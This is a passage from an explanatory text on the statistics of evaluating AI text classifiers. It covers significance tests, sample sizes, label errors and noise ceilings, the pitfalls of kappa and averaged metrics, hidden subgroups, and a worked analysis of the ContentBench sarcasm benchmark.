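Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each version of the test wrongly finds a difference between two equal groups, in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a threshold of 5%, the exact version's false positive rate averaged only 2%, which makes it needlessly strict. The asymptotic version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by much, and the mid-p version's rate never exceeded it. They recommend the mid-p version and advise against the exact one. *TRIAGE* (2026), a guide to assessing clinical AI models, also describes mid-p as often preferred for small and moderate samples.

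The smallest difference that counts as significant varies by one or two items between versions of the test, so anyone who reports a significant difference of four or five items should name the test. With any version, a small difference can still arise by chance. When two equally accurate models disagree on four items, one of them will get all four right one time in eight.

The three-post gap is far from significant under the exact test. The best model made two errors and the fifth-best made five. If the fifth-best model also made the best model's two errors, the posts that only one of them got wrong split 3 to 0, and $p$ is 0.25. If they share no errors, the split is 5 to 2 and $p$ is 0.45.

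Comparing every pair among five top models takes ten tests, which raises the chance that at least one difference looks significant by luck. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by ten, from 0.05 to 0.005, and then even 8 errors against none is not significant (p = 0.008). A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equal. Five errors against none is still some evidence for the model with none, and a user with no other information should probably pick it.

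### How many items are needed

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. The inputs are the size of the gap, the accepted rate of false alarms and the power, which is the chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For two models with scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ on separate random samples, the number of items each model needs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[ s_A(1-s_A) + s_B(1-s_B) \right]}{(s_A - s_B)^2}$$

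The value 1.96 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5% and the value 0.84 to a power of 80%.

The formula gives about 4,700 items for distinguishing a model at 99.0% from one at 99.5%, and about 200 for distinguishing 80% from 90%. In both cases the better model makes half as many errors as the weaker one, but errors are much rarer in the first case. The weaker model would make about 47 errors on the 4,700 easy items and about 39 on the 200 harder ones, so the two tests contain similar amounts of evidence. Most of the easy items make the test longer but provide almost no evidence about which model is better.

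This statistical case for harder items assumes that the ratio of the two models' errors is the same on hard items as on easy ones. If one model makes half as many errors as the other on both ordinary and difficult posts, a hard test can replace a much larger easy one. But the gap might stay at half a percentage point, with scores of 80.0% and 80.5% on the hard items. By the formula, the hard test would then need about 100,000 items, over twenty times as many as the easy test. The ranking might even reverse if the hard items require a different skill. We can't determine from statistics alone which of these will happen, so we need to check the assumption for each benchmark.

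Difficulty also doesn't make up for a very small sample. With 50 hard items, the smallest gap that the same formula can detect at around 80% to 90% accuracy is about 20 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) discusses a common argument for small tests, that nobody can guess the answer to a really hard problem. One solution to a famous open problem would be convincing. But a benchmark that nearly every model fails yields little information, and once models succeed on some items, the ordinary sampling limits apply again, because each item is still marked only right or wrong. The argument is weaker in text classification, because a model can always guess a label from the list.

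### Pairing, repeated runs and related items

Giving both models the same items usually reduces the number needed, because models tend to find the same items difficult. Miller's formula for the variance of the difference between two scores shows why:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{difference}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

When the models succeed and fail on the same items, the covariance is positive, and subtracting it lowers the total variance. For scores of 99.0% and 99.5%, the test still needs 4,700 items if the two models' errors are unrelated, but only about 1,600 if the better model's errors are all among the weaker model's. Wang compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the paired variance was usually close to the variance of a single model's score, or about half the unpaired total. By that rule of thumb, the test needs about 2,300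 items. Anyone who has the item-level results can make the paired comparison without further testing, but most leaderboards publish only overall scores.

A model may also give different labels to the same text on different runs. Wang separates this prediction noise from the data noise that comes from the choice of items:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}$$

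Running each item several times and averaging reduces only the second part. Miller calculates the effect for items whose chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two runs per item cut the variance of a model's score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang found that an unpaired comparison between typical models needs a gap of about 11 points to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

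Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, reduces prediction noise. Miller advises against it because the noise may move from the part that averaging can remove to the part that it can't. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, fit this explanation. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total was about the same. In classification, when the model answers with the label alone, a better solution is to score each item by the probability that the model assigns to the reference label. This removes the prediction noise without repeated runs.

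Error bars from repeated runs can also be misleading. If a researcher runs a model on the same 500 posts ten times and reports the spread of the ten scores, that spread reflects only prediction noise. Wang points out that this is the right measure for someone who cares only about those 500 posts. Most people want to know how a model will do on new texts, and for them it understates the uncertainty.

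Related items violate the independence that all the formulas so far assume. On reading tests that ask several questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of its questions wrong. Miller's correction adds up the correlations within each group of questions. On DROP, a reading test with 588 groups of questions, the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one.

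Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 10 variants from each of 10 templates, still 100 problems, it was 9.2 points. The textbook approximation is that $m$ items from each source multiply the variance by

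$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar the results are within a source. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at about 0.74 for the templates, so ten variants multiply the variance by about 7.7. By this formula, the 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones.

Corrections that use only the test data work poorly when there are few sources. On the ten-template tests, intervals based on resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Qiu got close to 95% by estimating $\rho$ from other templates and widening the ordinary intervals to match. The size of the effect depends heavily on the material. For tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified, $\rho$ was typically only about 0.03. Classification benchmarks are at risk if their makers write many posts from one prompt or take many from one author. A hard split aimed at a single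 kind of error may well draw on few sources.

### The noise ceiling

Everything so far takes the reference labels as correct. Wrong labels lower the noise ceiling, the highest score that a perfect classifier could expect, and they also affect how imperfect models score. Let $w$ be the share of items with a wrong reference label, $t$ the model's accuracy on the other items, and $m$ the share of the wrongly labelled items on which the model gives the same wrong label. Its agreement with the reference is

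$$A = (1-w)\,t + w\,m$$

A perfect classifier has $t = 1$ and $m = 0$, so its score is $1-w$.

If 1% of the labels in a 500-post test are wrong, five posts are mislabeled, while a gap of half a point is only two or three posts. In the running example, the fifth-best model matched 495 labels. If those were the 495 correct labels, it would have made no real mistakes. The best model matched 498 labels, so it must have reproduced at least three of the wrong ones. The leaderboard would then rank a model that made mistakes above one that made none. A larger test wouldn't help, because the number of wrong labels would grow in proportion.

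A score above the noise ceiling is therefore a warning sign. Unless the estimate of the ceiling is too low, the model must have reproduced some of the wrong labels. It may have memorised them from a leaked copy of the test, or it may share a systematic misreading with the people or models that assigned them. If there are only two possible labels, any mistake on a mislabelled item is also scored as correct. Memorisation is most likely when the wrong labels are random slips, such as a glowing film review marked as negative, since a model that had never seen the label would have little reason to repeat it.

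New items can help check for memorisation. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced a new test matched in difficulty to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and models that were more likely to generate GSM8K problems word for word tended to lose more. Many leading models showed little or no drop.

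The ceiling is harder to calculate for tests graded by software. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reported that about 30% of the tasks in the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro were broken, yet the best pass rate was 80.3%. A model can score above 70% without memorisation because some of the broken tasks accept incomplete solutions.

### What happens when researchers correct the labels

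Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged items whose label conflicted with a trained classifier's confident prediction. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was reviewed. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. The average error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%. The rates for the text datasets were 1.1% in newsgroup posts sorted by topic, 2.9% in IMDB film reviews and 3.9% in Amazon reviews.

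Most of the 725 errors in the IMDB test set were texts that people read differently rather than clear mistakes. A majority of workers chose the opposite label in only 173 cases, or 0.7% of the test set. In the other 552, no answer had a majority.

Northcutt and colleagues then corrected the labels of two image benchmarks and found that the ranking of the models didn't change. This is less reassuring for saturated benchmarks, where the gaps between top models are often smaller than these error rates. On the mislabelled images alone, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and matched the corrected labels less often. Many of the labelling mistakes followed patterns, which the larger models had learned. These were image classifiers trained on similarly labelled data, so the result may not hold for today's language models with written instructions.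 But it shows that a model can exceed the noise ceiling without having seen the test.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, used language models to find the faults. They gave samples from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer differed from the official one. They corrected official answers that were wrong and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a score of 100% should be attainable. The method misses a fault when every model gives the official answer, so some faulty questions probably remain.

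The benchmark closest to text classification was TabFact, in which a model decides whether a statement about a table is true or false. Vendrow and colleagues removed 27 of the 200 sampled items and relabelled 3. Faults in the benchmark had caused about 75% of the models' apparent errors.

On the 173 remaining items, 24 models made between 0 and 17 errors each. Twenty made at most five, and the other four, all smaller and cheaper models such as GPT-4o mini, made between 12 and 17. Cleaning the labels thus left a clear division between two groups of models without adding harder items. Twelve errors against none give an exact p-value of 0.0005. Within the top group, the widest gap is five errors against none, which again gives 0.0625. Clean labels make each error more informative about the model, but there are still too few errors to rank the best twenty.

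Cleaning doesn't always change a comparison. If two models both fail on a mislabelled item, the item isn't discordant, and removing it leaves McNemar's test unchanged. Cleaning helps when it removes bad items on which the models disagreed. Vendrow and colleagues do not report how many pairwise comparisons became significant after cleaning, so their study is stronger evidence about the models' reliability than about their rankings.

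The remaining errors can also lead to better tests, because a rare error on a general test can expose a weakness that a targeted set measures easily. When Vendrow and colleagues read the models' reasoning, they noticed that some models named the first of two events when asked which happened second. They generated more questions of the same form, and three models failed on over 85% of them.

### Items on which people disagree

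Even after researchers correct labelling mistakes, some texts have no single correct label. Na and Kim (2026) studied this in *ReviewMap*, using comments from peer reviews of scientific papers. The main task was to decide whether a comment assesses the paper's claims and methods or judges the value of its contribution, with a third label for comments that do neither. Five people independently labelled 470 comments, and the most common label for each comment became the reference. Two panels of three models labelled the same comments. One panel used freely downloadable models and the other used leading commercial models.

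| Comments | Number | Open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five people agreed | 352 | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| At least one person disagreed | 118 | 70.3% | 74.6% |
| All | 470 | 90.0% | 91.5% |

The overall score of about 90% combines two different results. On the unanimous comments, both panels are close to the ceiling and differ by 0.6 points. On the contested comments, they differ by 4.3 points. This larger gap is not enough to show that contested items reveal differences between models, because it amounts to only five comments. A net difference of five cannot be significant in an exact McNemar test, even if every discordant comment favoured the commercial models.

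We also shouldn't assume that 100% is attainable on the contested comments. Across all 470 comments, a randomly chosen pair of the five annotators agreed 88.1% of the time. Since every pair agreed on the unanimous comments, pairs must have agreed only about 53% of the time on the contested ones. From this we estimate that a typical annotator matched the majority label, which includes their own vote, on about 73% of the contested comments. Both panels of models scored close to that. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual people often disagree with the majority label too, so we can't tell whether a model's score is good without knowing how well a person would do.

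Omar and colleagues propose a test that does not require a known ceiling. For each item, it replaces one randomly chosen human label with the model's label and measures whether agreement within the group falls. By default, a model passes if the data show that disagreement rises by less than 10%. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the standard prompt, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Around 100 items were often enough for the test. A pass means that the model is an acceptable substitute for a typical annotator, but it does not show which of two good models is better.

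Benchmark makers often discard contested items. In Na and Kim's data, this would raise both panels' scores from around 90% to around 97% without any change in the models. It would also remove the comments on which the panels differed most, so the benchmark would be closer to saturation from the start. The benchmark would no longer represent the task, because a quarter of the comments were contested, and anyone who uses a model on real reviews has to label those too.

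Discarding items on which models disagree, as the ContentBench jury did, has a similar effect. In Na and Kim's study, the three open models' label matched the human reference 95.8% of the time when they were unanimous and 56.5% when they were not. A benchmark built only from unanimous items would therefore consist mostly of items such models already handle well.

Keeping the contested items is also a problem, because their reference labels are unstable. Suppose that 60% of all readers would call a post sarcastic. A panel of five people would still label it sincere about a third of the time, and a model's score on that post would depend on which five people the researchers recruited. Na and Kim report the two groups of comments separately, so readers can see how well the models do on clear cases and how much of the remaining disagreement is on texts that also divide people.

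## How overall agreement hides failure on single labels

A model that makes five errors on a 500-post test scores 99%, whichever labels the errors fall on. If each error falls on a different label, the model is probably good at all of the labels, but if all five fall on a label with only ten posts, the model misses half of the posts with that label.

### The cost of a weak label

Every item has exactly one reference label, so overall agreement $A$ is a weighted average of the recalls. With $p_i$ for the share of items that have reference label $i$, and $r_i$ for the model's recall on that label,

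$$A = \sum_i p_i r_i \qquad 1 - A = \sum_i p_i (1 - r_i)$$

A label with share $p$ and recall $r$ therefore lowers overall agreement by $p(1-r)$. A label on 2% of the items can lower it by at most two points, even if the model never finds the label. For a given overall agreement $A$, the lowest possible recall on one label is $1 - (1-A)/p$, or zero if that is negative.

| Share of items with the label | Lowest possible recall at 97% agreement | Lowest possible recall at 99% agreement |
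|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 40% | 80% |
| 10% | 70% | 90% |
| 20% | 85% | 95% |

Benchmark makers can limit the problem by including the same number of examples for each label. With five equally common labels, an overall accuracy of 99% guarantees a recall of at least 95% on each. But the problem returns when people use the model on real text, where the label they care about, such as hate speech, is often rare.

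Suppose 20 of 1,000 posts are hateful. Model A finds 10 of them and flags no harmless posts. Model B finds all 20 but also flags 20 harmless posts. Model C never flags anything.

| Model | Agreement | Recall on hateful posts | Precision on hateful posts | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 50% | 100% | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| B | 98% | 100% | 50% | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| C | 98% | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0.49 |

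Models B and C have the same overall agreement, although B finds every hateful post and C finds none. Kappa and macro-F1 clearly separate B from C, but A and B have the same score on each to two decimals. A moderator would not consider A and B equivalent, because A leaves 10 hateful posts online and B takes down 20 harmless ones.

A formula from Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, explains why kappa can't separate A from B. Let $a$ be the number of hateful posts that the model finds, $b$ the number it misses, $c$ the number of false alarms and $d$ the number of harmless posts that it leaves alone. With two labels, kappa is the harmonic mean of

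$$\alpha = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+b)(b+d)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \beta = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+c)(c+d)}$$

For model A, $\alpha$ is 0.495 and $\beta$ is 1, almost the same as its recall and precision. This happens whenever one label is rare and the model makes few errors on the common one. Kappa (0.66) is therefore close to the rare label's F1 score (0.67), and like F1 it doesn't show whether recall or precision is low.

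Macro-F1 can also hide failure on a single label when a test has many labels. MASSIVE has 60, so an F1 of zero on one of them lowers the average by at most 1.7 points. The only safe way to find a weak label is to check the precision and recall of each one.

Recall estimates for rare labels are often very uncertain. Model A found 10 of 20 hateful posts, so the 95% Wilson interval for its recall runs from 30% to 70%. A 500-post test with the same mix has only ten hateful posts. If a model finds all ten, its true recall might still be as low as 72%. If it finds five, its five errors are too few for the exact McNemar test to show a significant difference from a perfect model. Measuring a recall of about 50% to within five points requires roughly 380 posts with the label. If 2% of posts have the label, a random sample would need about 19,000 posts to include that many.

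### The kappa paradox

Kappa can be low even when two labellers agree on nearly everything. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this "kappa paradox" in 1990. It arises when both labellers use one label for most items, because they would then often agree by chance, which leaves little room to do better than chance.

Suppose a model labels 99% of hateful posts and 99% of harmless posts correctly. If half of all posts are hateful, its kappa is 0.98. If 2% are hateful, its kappa is 0.79, although its agreement is still 99% and its recall on each label hasn't changed. This drop, which critics regard as an artefact, reflects a real fall in the model's precision on hateful posts, from 99% to 67%, so a third of the posts it flags as hateful are now harmless.

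In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators read 57 reports of clinical trials and noted, among other things, whether each trial had randomized individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement on this question was 84%, but kappa was 0.04, with a 95% interval from −1 to 1. Zec and colleagues recommend replacing kappa with AC1, which was 0.88 here. AC1 calculates chance agreement differently and never puts it above 50%.

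Whether that is an improvement depends on what the coefficient is for. For someone looking for weak labels, a low kappa is a useful warning, and AC1 removes it. One evaluator never answered "communities", and the other two gave that answer four and six times, so the three never all agreed on it. The AC1 of 0.88 does not show this. In the example of the hateful posts, AC1 is 0.99 for model A and 0.98 for model C, which never flags anything. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a scenario in which all the agreement is on one label, and there kappa is negative while AC1 is close to the observed agreement.

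Delgado and Tibau object to kappa for a different reason. They found very unbalanced cases in which a worse classifier gets the higher kappa, although kappa is usually defended in machine learning as at least comparable between models scored against the same reference labels. They advise against using it to compare classifiers in general. *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends calculating each category's own contribution to kappa, which at least shows where a low value comes from.

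### Agreement between models on rare labels

Researchers without human labels sometimes treat agreement between models as a sign that the labels are right. Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MultiSoc-4D* on more than 58,000 social media comments, mostly in Bengali. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok each labelled a quarter of the comments for topic, sentiment, hate speech and sarcasm, and all four labelled the same 20%.

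On the shared comments, the rate of full agreement was 96% for "not sarcastic" and zero for "sarcastic". For hate speech, it was 95% for "no" and 1% for "yes". Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was −0.001 for sarcasm. Pramanik and colleagues conclude that the models agree more often on more common labels. This holds for the yes-or-no questions but only loosely for topics, where the models agreed more often on "technology" (30%) than on the much more common "national" (9%).

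Simple arithmetic explains some of this pattern. Pramanik and colleagues also had people label a sample of 500 comments, and the table shows how often each labeller used the two rare labels.

| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

If the four models had labeled comments sarcastic at random, at the rates in the table, all four would still have answered "not sarcastic" on about 90% of the sample. So 96% agreement on that label is very weak evidence that the models can recognize sarcasm.

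Pramanik and colleagues report that the models missed 75% of the sarcastic comments and 79.9% of the hateful ones. These figures seem to come from comparing label counts, not from matching comments one by one. They also don't fit the counts in the table, where the models used the sarcastic label about 39% as often as people did and the hateful label about 30% as often. Nor can counts establish recall, the share of sarcastic or hateful comments that a model correctly labels. Claude used "sarcastic" nearly as often as people did, but perhaps on different comments.

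The study attributes the failure to the instructions, which told labellers to answer "other", "neutral" or "no" when in doubt. This rule probably contributed, but the study didn't test a prompt without it. Claude had the same instructions and used the rare labels much more often than the other three models, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation.

Rare labels missed at this stage also affect any model trained on the data. Pramanik and colleagues trained smaller classifiers on the labels that the four models had produced. Mistral 7B, one of the best of these classifiers on sarcasm, reached 93% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.48 against the human labels, the same scores that a classifier would get if it never predicted "sarcastic".

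### Subgroups that have no label

Overall agreement is a weighted average of the agreement on each group of items, whether the items are divided by label or in any other way. The recall on a label is likewise a weighted average of the recalls on its subgroups, so a model can fail on a small subgroup and barely lower the label's recall. Unlike the labels, these subgroups are not marked in the data, and a confusion matrix cannot reveal them.

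Medical researchers call this hidden stratification. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with 98.1% recall. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures by type. Recall on the 38 subtle ones was only 90%, which lowered overall recall by about 0.6 points.

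Their more alarming example was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A standard model had an AUC of 0.87, where AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with the condition higher than one without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A radiologist reviewed the errors and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients who had already been treated, although the untreated patients are the ones in danger.

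Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding such subgroups. Experts can list the subgroups in advance and label the test set for them, but they will miss any they didn't think of. They can also look through the model's errors for patterns, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains, though rare patterns are easy to overlook. Or an algorithm can group similar items and compare the error rates. In the pneumothorax images, simple clustering produced a group with many errors, in which 17% of the patients had drains, and a group with few errors, in which 84% did. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, clustering hardly separated the known subgroups.

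Finding the subgroups on which a model fails is still an open problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that for medical models, these subgroups often don't match the information that developers have about patients. Clustering usually relies on the model's internal representation of each item, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this representation may lack the feature that causes the errors, because networks learn during training to ignore irrelevant variation.

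Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a single number, called harmony, for how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. An algorithm first divides the items into $k$ groups, putting two items together if the model's predicted probabilities for them are similar. Let $w_i$ be the share of items in group $i$, $a_i$ the model's accuracy on the group and $\mu$ its overall accuracy. Each group then gets a weight that shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the overall figure:

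$$K_i = e^{-\left(\frac{a_i - \mu}{b}\right)^2} \qquad q_i = \frac{w_i K_i}{\sum_j w_j K_j}$$

The constant $b$ sets how quickly the weight shrinks. Harmony is the entropy of these weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, scaled so that the maximum is 1:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated harmony, a measure of how evenly a model performs, for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Larger models performed more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families but less evenly in the Qwen and Llama families. As two OLMo models trained further, their harmony dipped and then rose steadily. Their overall accuracy barely improved, so it would not have shown most of that change.

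Uzunoğlu and colleagues also removed very similar items from each benchmark. Scores stayed stable on benchmarks with high harmony but often changed significantly on those with low harmony. The researchers take this as evidence that low harmony makes a score misleading. But they removed as little as 5% of the items from benchmarks with high harmony and up to 50% from those with low harmony, so larger changes in the low-harmony scores were to be expected.

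Harmony has two more basic problems. Because the formula includes group size, a model with 99% accuracy on each of two groups gets a harmony of only 0.47 if one group has 90% of the items. And if two groups are the same size, harmony is always 1, however different the accuracies are. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use accuracies of 90% on microbiology and 50% on plant biology as an example of an uninformative average, yet if the two groups were equal in size, their formula would give this model the maximum harmony of 1.

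Accuracy on each group of questions is more informative than overall accuracy, as long as the groups are large enough. On MMLU's college physics questions, Qwen3-14B beat the smaller Qwen3-4B by 69.6% to 58.8%, but the smaller model was ahead on special relativity (71.4% to 57.1%) and electromagnetism (83.3% to 66.7%). Those two groups contain only 14 and 6 questions, so these are leads of two questions and one question. The study also describes ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, as "overwhelmed" by biology, but in its own breakdown biology makes up 24% of the items, behind general scientific principles at 33%.

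### Equal scores with different errors

Two models with the same score can make different mistakes. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions, and on GPQA, which has 448 expert-level science questions. Any two top-performing models, defined as those with accuracy above 60%, gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of the GPQA questions. The prompts were fixed and the models' settings ruled out random variation, so rerunning the models would not have removed the differences.

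Disagreement on this scale is possible only because the scores were far from the ceiling. When two models give different answers, at least one of them must be wrong, so their rate of disagreement $D$ can't exceed their combined error rates:

$$D \le (1 - s_A) + (1 - s_B)$$

Two models that disagree on 38% of the questions can't have an average accuracy above 81%. If both score 99%, they disagree on at most 2% of items, or ten posts in a test of 500. Yang and Wang's range is therefore weak evidence about models on a saturated benchmark.

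Even a small share of errors can change the result of a study. Suppose a researcher compares two forums with 25,000 comments each, and 2% of the comments in both are hateful. One model finds 75% of the hateful comments in the first forum and 25% in the second, with no false alarms. It agrees with the reference labels on 99% of all comments, but it makes hate speech look three times as common in the first forum (1.5% against 0.5%). A model with the opposite pattern also scores 99%, but makes hate speech look three times as common in the second.

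Labelling errors matter more when the true difference between groups is small. With two equally large groups and 99% agreement overall, errors can shift the difference by at most two percentage points. That is too little to change which of two forums has more complaints if the true rates are 40% and 20%, but it can create or reverse a difference when the label is rare.

### Effects on research results

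Yang and Wang state the general condition for a regression in which a model has produced the outcome variable. If $Y$ is the true label, $\hat{Y}$ the model's label and $X$ the explanatory variables, ordinary least squares gives unbiased estimates only if the errors average zero at every value of $X$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y} - Y \mid X] = 0$$

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether this holds. Yang and Wang demonstrate the consequences with 10,000 simulated patients, about half of whom receive a new antibiotic. The outcome is whether a patient's record mentions a side effect. The drug's true effect is 1.0 on the log-odds scale, so it multiplies the odds of a side effect by about 2.7. Three simulated annotators read the records.

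| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 | 4.2 |

The two accurate annotators differ by only 0.2 points in accuracy, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other much more dangerous. Both estimates are further from the truth than the 85% accurate annotator's. The simulation proves that this can happen but not how often it does, because Yang and Wang chose the error rates, and differences of 24 and 27 points between patient groups are large.

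Yang and Wang's reanalyses of two published studies are more realistic. The first study was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American elementary schools. Trained raters scored the pupils' essays, and their scores showed that the programme improved writing on social studies topics, with an effect size of 0.44. Yang and Wang had eight freely downloadable models score the same essays. All eight sets of scores showed a significant improvement, but the estimated effect sizes ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. For science topics, the estimates ranged from 0.11 to 0.22.

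All eight social studies estimates were below the human estimate, so the choice of model was only part of the problem. Random scoring noise may explain some of the shortfall, because it shrinks effects expressed in standard deviations. Similarity to the human scores was also a poor guide to which estimate was best. The model whose scores correlated most strongly with the raters' (0.73) gave a fairly modest effect. The largest effect, which was also the closest to the original, came from a model with a correlation of 0.65.

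The second study concerned economic news on Russia's largest state television network. Crowd workers had judged whether each news fragment attributed events to Russian officials, and the original researchers found that good news was about 24 percentage points more likely than bad news to be attributed to them. With labels from the same number of models, some estimates agreed with the original, but in two, bad news was more likely to be attributed to officials.

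This reversal is the most striking result in the paper, but agreement was low, so it isn't an example of high agreement hiding a problem. Pairs of annotators, including the original crowd workers, disagreed on 29% to 66% of the fragments. Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B, whose estimates had opposite signs, disagreed on half of them, so their average accuracy can't be above 75%, whatever the right labels are. The two models probably interpreted the question differently, and checking a small sample of fragments would have revealed the disagreement before anyone ran a regression. The case is good evidence against choosing an annotator by its score on a general benchmark such as MMLU-Pro, but much weaker evidence about models that score 99% on the task at hand.

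Yang and Wang recommend choosing the model before the analysis, repeating the main estimates with several different models, and having people label a subset of the texts to correct systematic errors. Comparing models takes little work when they score near the ceiling. If two models each score 99% on 50,000 comments, they disagree on at most 1,000, which a person could read. But reading the disagreements can't reveal mistakes that the models share. In the Bengali sample, people marked 35 comments as sarcastic, while ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini used the label only 21 times between them. All three must therefore have missed the same 14 or more sarcastic comments, and none of those would appear in a list of their disagreements.

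## ContentBench: a sarcasm test as a worked case

Most models also failed on sarcasm in ContentBench, which Haman published in February 2026. The best low-cost models matched about 97 to 99% of the reference labels, while three of the 59 models tested missed every post in the hard split. Haman lists every model's scores, so we can work out what the hard split adds to the core split and which of its scores are misleading.

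### How Haman built it

The benchmark's first and so far only part consists of 1,000 invented posts about invented academic papers. Republishing real posts would have raised problems of consent, platform rules and data protection. Each post has one of five labels: genuine praise, genuine critique, sarcastic critique, neutral query, or procedural statement. Procedural statements describe standard scientific practice, such as preregistering a study.

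GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote half of the posts. Their instructions were to write posts that would be easy for a human expert to understand but very hard for a standard language model to classify, because such models rely on keywords and literal meaning. Sarcastic posts had to praise weak data in exaggerated terms. Each post had to make a single point in about 80 words.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 formed the jury and labelled the candidates with the same short prompt that the tested models later received. A post could enter the core split only if all three gave it the label that the writing prompt had asked for. The jury was unanimous on 500 of 518 candidates, which filled the split with 100 posts per label. The unanimity rule removed only 18 posts, so the core posts are clear cases mainly because the two models wrote them that way.

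To select the 500 sarcastic posts in the hard split, Haman first ran the candidates through GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, and discarded every post it classified as sarcastic. Haman then kept only the remaining posts that the jury unanimously judged to be sarcastic.

The tests took place in September 2025. Haman counted a model as low-cost if its provider listed an input price of at most 15 cents per million tokens. Nearly all the models answered without a separate reasoning phase, because reasoning makes the cost hard to predict. The exceptions were models from the GPT-5 series, which ran with minimal reasoning.

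### How models misread the posts

On the core split, the average model did well on four of the five labels.

| Reference label | Mean recall | Median recall | Middle half of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine critique | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| Neutral query | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Genuine praise | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Procedural statement | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
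| Sarcastic critique | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.14 to 0.93 |

A quarter of the models found at most 14% of the sarcastic posts, and another quarter found at least 92.5%, so the mean of 0.52 for sarcasm doesn't describe a typical model.

One of the posts that most models got wrong praises a classroom trial of two-minute mindfulness sessions before exams. The writer is "deeply impressed" and calls the result "robust, scalable impact". The trial found a gain of 0.8 points on a 100-point test, with a p-value of 0.049 and an effect size of about 0.08. Only 11 of the 59 models labelled the post as sarcastic, and the other 48 chose "genuine praise".

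Every evaluative word in the post is positive, so a model that relies on the wording will label it praise. To recognize the criticism, a reader has to know that a gain of 0.8 points in 100 is trivial and that a p-value of 0.049 only just passes the usual threshold, and then notice that such a result doesn't justify this much enthusiasm. All 48 models made the same error, which supports this explanation, although the labels alone don't show how any model reached its answer.

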